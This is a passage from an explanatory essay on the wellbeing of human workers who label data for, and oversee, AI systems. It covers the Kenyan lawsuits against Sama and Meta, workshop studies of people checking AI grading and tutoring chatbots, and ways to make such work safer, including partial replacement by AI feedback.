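A separate lawsuit, reported in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026), concerns AI training more directly. The headline calls the 30 former Sama workers moderators, but much of the work they describe is labelling images, audio and video, including footage from Meta's smart glasses, to train Meta's AI.

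One worker says he learned only on his first day that his tasks would be sexual. When he protested, he says, managers gave him a non-disclosure agreement to sign. Another worker filed a schedule that set aside 46 minutes for breaks and 28 for well-being in a seven-hour shift. By January 2026 the shift lasted eight hours and 26 minutes, and the break was down to 30 minutes.

No court has tested these allegations. The first worker also says that Sama made him redundant on 30 April 2026 to avoid dealing with the group's complaints. Sama had announced 1,108 redundancies that month after Meta ended a major contract, which could explain his dismissal without any retaliation. Either way, his job depended on Meta, which did not formally employ him.

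### How common the harm is

These cases don't show how often training AI damages people's health. Perrigo interviewed four of about 36 workers, so the rate in that group could be anywhere from about 11%, if only those four were harmed, to 100%. People with bad experiences have more reason to contact a journalist or join a lawsuit, which makes harm look more common, but non-disclosure agreements and fear of losing work keep others quiet.

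The work also varies widely. AI companies hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and judge answers in their own fields, usually for much higher pay. In the United States, contract workers who rate answers from Google's models have complained about pay and job security. A figure from a team that reads about sexual abuse all day would be a poor estimate for either group.

A better study would assess workers' mental health before they start and follow them for several years, even if they quit. It would also compare them with people in similar jobs at the same company who don't see disturbing material. Companies could make this much easier by letting former workers speak to researchers.

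### Checking an AI's marking

Overseeing AI can be unpleasant even when the material is harmless. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held four workshops with a total of 12 computer scientists and psychologists who had graded students' work. Each person had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

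Most participants started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They soon found this was inefficient and they couldn't finish. Some felt frustrated or bored, and others felt useless. One participant blamed "old habits" of grading, which the layout of the answers encouraged.

Participants thought of ways to check only some of the answers, but their choices affected which students would benefit. One person concentrated on answers with full marks, because errors there seemed quickest to find. That person felt bad about only ever taking points away, and the approach could not help students who had failed unfairly. Another looked for students whom the AI might have failed by mistake, and found the work more satisfying. Some participants also suggested checking whatever was easiest or most fun, which would make the job more pleasant but might leave the worst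 errors uncorrected.

Two groups designed screens without "accept" and "reject" buttons for individual tests, so that reviewers wouldn't feel they had to grade each one. One participant wanted to start with the marks the AI was least confident about, "where they need me most". That would direct effort well if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, but it would make errors in high-confidence marks easier to miss. Other ideas included reminders to take breaks, a page for sharing odd answers with colleagues, and a chatbot to discuss decisions with. Faas and colleagues warn that a humanlike AI could bias reviewers. These were paper designs, so the workshops can't show whether any of them would help people catch more errors.

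### Three months of reading chatbot logs

Faas and colleagues put some similar ideas into practice in their study of eight statistics tutors. They held two workshops with the tutors, gave them four questionnaires and sat in on their weekly meetings. In the ninth week, the researchers made six changes.

| Change | What it did | Tutors' response |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations by length and other features | Valued it; the work became more varied |
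| Peer sharing | Let tutors show conversations to one another | Valued it; it created a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | Useful, but they wanted it more often |
| Student messages | Let tutors write to a student directly | Help felt more targeted, but students couldn't reply |
| Save for later | Let tutors put a conversation aside | Little discussed; one tutor used it to get advice from colleagues |
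| Revised assistant | Changed the assistant's instructions once, using tutors' comments | Made the purpose clearer, but they wanted continual changes |

After the changes, all but one tutor gave higher ratings for mastery, or how well they understood and could do the job. Ratings for connection to other people stayed the same or fell for all but one, even though the tutors praised the sharing feature. Faas and colleagues suggest that a little contact made the tutors more aware of how much they lacked.

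The tutors had plenty of autonomy throughout, and the workload was manageable. But one called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's real job was to help students. The tutors found the work somewhat less tolerable as the semester went on, though this may be because their other work also increases towards the end of a semester. The study had eight people, no comparison group and about three weeks of using the new features, so it is better at identifying problems than at measuring how well the changes worked.

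It also found that tutors contradicted one another, and one tutor noticed treating the same behaviour as a fault in one conversation and as the opposite in another. Nobody had told them exactly how the assistant should behave. Training a model on contradictory judgements produces a compromise that nobody chose. Faas and colleagues argue that someone, such as the teaching team, has to set the standard and take responsibility for it.

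Making the work more rewarding can make it less effective. Several tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's conversations, but a tutor who learns from the assistant what a good explanation looks like may become worse at noticing its bad ones.

### Making the work safer

A limit on daily exposure is the most direct protection for people who handle disturbing material. But if workers read 70 passages a shift instead of 250, labelling the same text takes about 3.6 times as many shifts, and the total exposure across all shifts stays the same unless the company labels less material.

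Rotating people through the job also spreads the exposure. This should help if harm builds up over time, but it could make things worse if a single item can cause lasting harm, because more people would see such items. One moderator in the Nairobi case says that the first video he reviewed, on his first day, showed militants murdering five prisoners. The court cases don't show which pattern is more common. Either way, recruiters should tell applicants what they will see. This moderator says nobody told him.

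Counselling works only if people have time to use it. The four workers Perrigo interviewed said sessions were rare because of pressure to be productive, so an employer that offers counselling also needs to lower its productivity targets to allow for time spent in sessions. Workers may also need care after the job ends. A client could pay for it in advance, so that workers don't depend on a contractor that has lost its contract or on a lawsuit that takes years.

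Higher pay is fairer but doesn't reduce workers' exposure to explicit content, and a bonus for handling it can make the work harder to leave. OpenAI believed that workers could opt out without penalty, but a junior labeller who gave up the bonus would have lost more than a quarter of their combined basic pay and bonus. An employer could keep paying the bonus for several months after someone moves to other work.

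Workers could also have the authority to stop a task. Sama says it ended the image project immediately because its East African team objected, which suggests that the people closest to the material can recognise a request nobody should carry out. However, the labellers lost income when Sama then cancelled the rest of the work. People will be more willing to object if they know they will still get paid. Being able to suspend the assistant when it kept giving bad explanations might have made the tutors' work feel more worthwhile than sending comments did.

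Contractors may be unable to pay for all this alone. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, reports that The Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, has called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. The group objects to workers having to pursue a contractor instead of the company that benefits from their work. Making clients share liability would give them a reason to pay for safer conditions, though some might move the work to another country.

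### Replacing raters with AI

Developers can also have a model give the feedback, a method called AI feedback. The model compares two answers against written principles and chooses the better one. The developer then trains a reward model on these choices, much as it would on people's choices. A model can also label abusive text, as OpenAI's detector partly did. After training on the labels made in Kenya, the detector could check text that no person had read.

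AI feedback is cheap and spares people from seeing the material, but it can miss problems that a person would raise. One Sama worker had to label a story that began with a clear sexual assault and later became ambiguous about consent. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence, and the documents Perrigo saw contain no reply. A model might have chosen a label and applied the same rule to thousands of similar passages without anyone noticing that the instructions didn't cover them. When human raters disagree, as the tutors did, they at least show that the standard is unclear.

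People also have to write the principles and decide whether the model applies them correctly. Replacing raters ends their jobs, and the Sama workers in 2022 did not see losing the work as a relief.

A company could let AI label most of the material and have people check a random sample. If a model labelled 10,000 passages and people checked 500, they would read 95% less. If they found 20 wrong labels, the company could be fairly confident that the overall error rate was between about 2.6% and 6.1%.

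This works less well for rare kinds of abuse because, as with cancers among cleared mammograms, a random sample would contain very few examples. To test the model on such passages, the company would have to select likely examples for people to review. Those reviewers would read far fewer passages than Sama's workers did, but a much larger share would be among the worst, so the reviewers would still need limits, care and the right to refuse.
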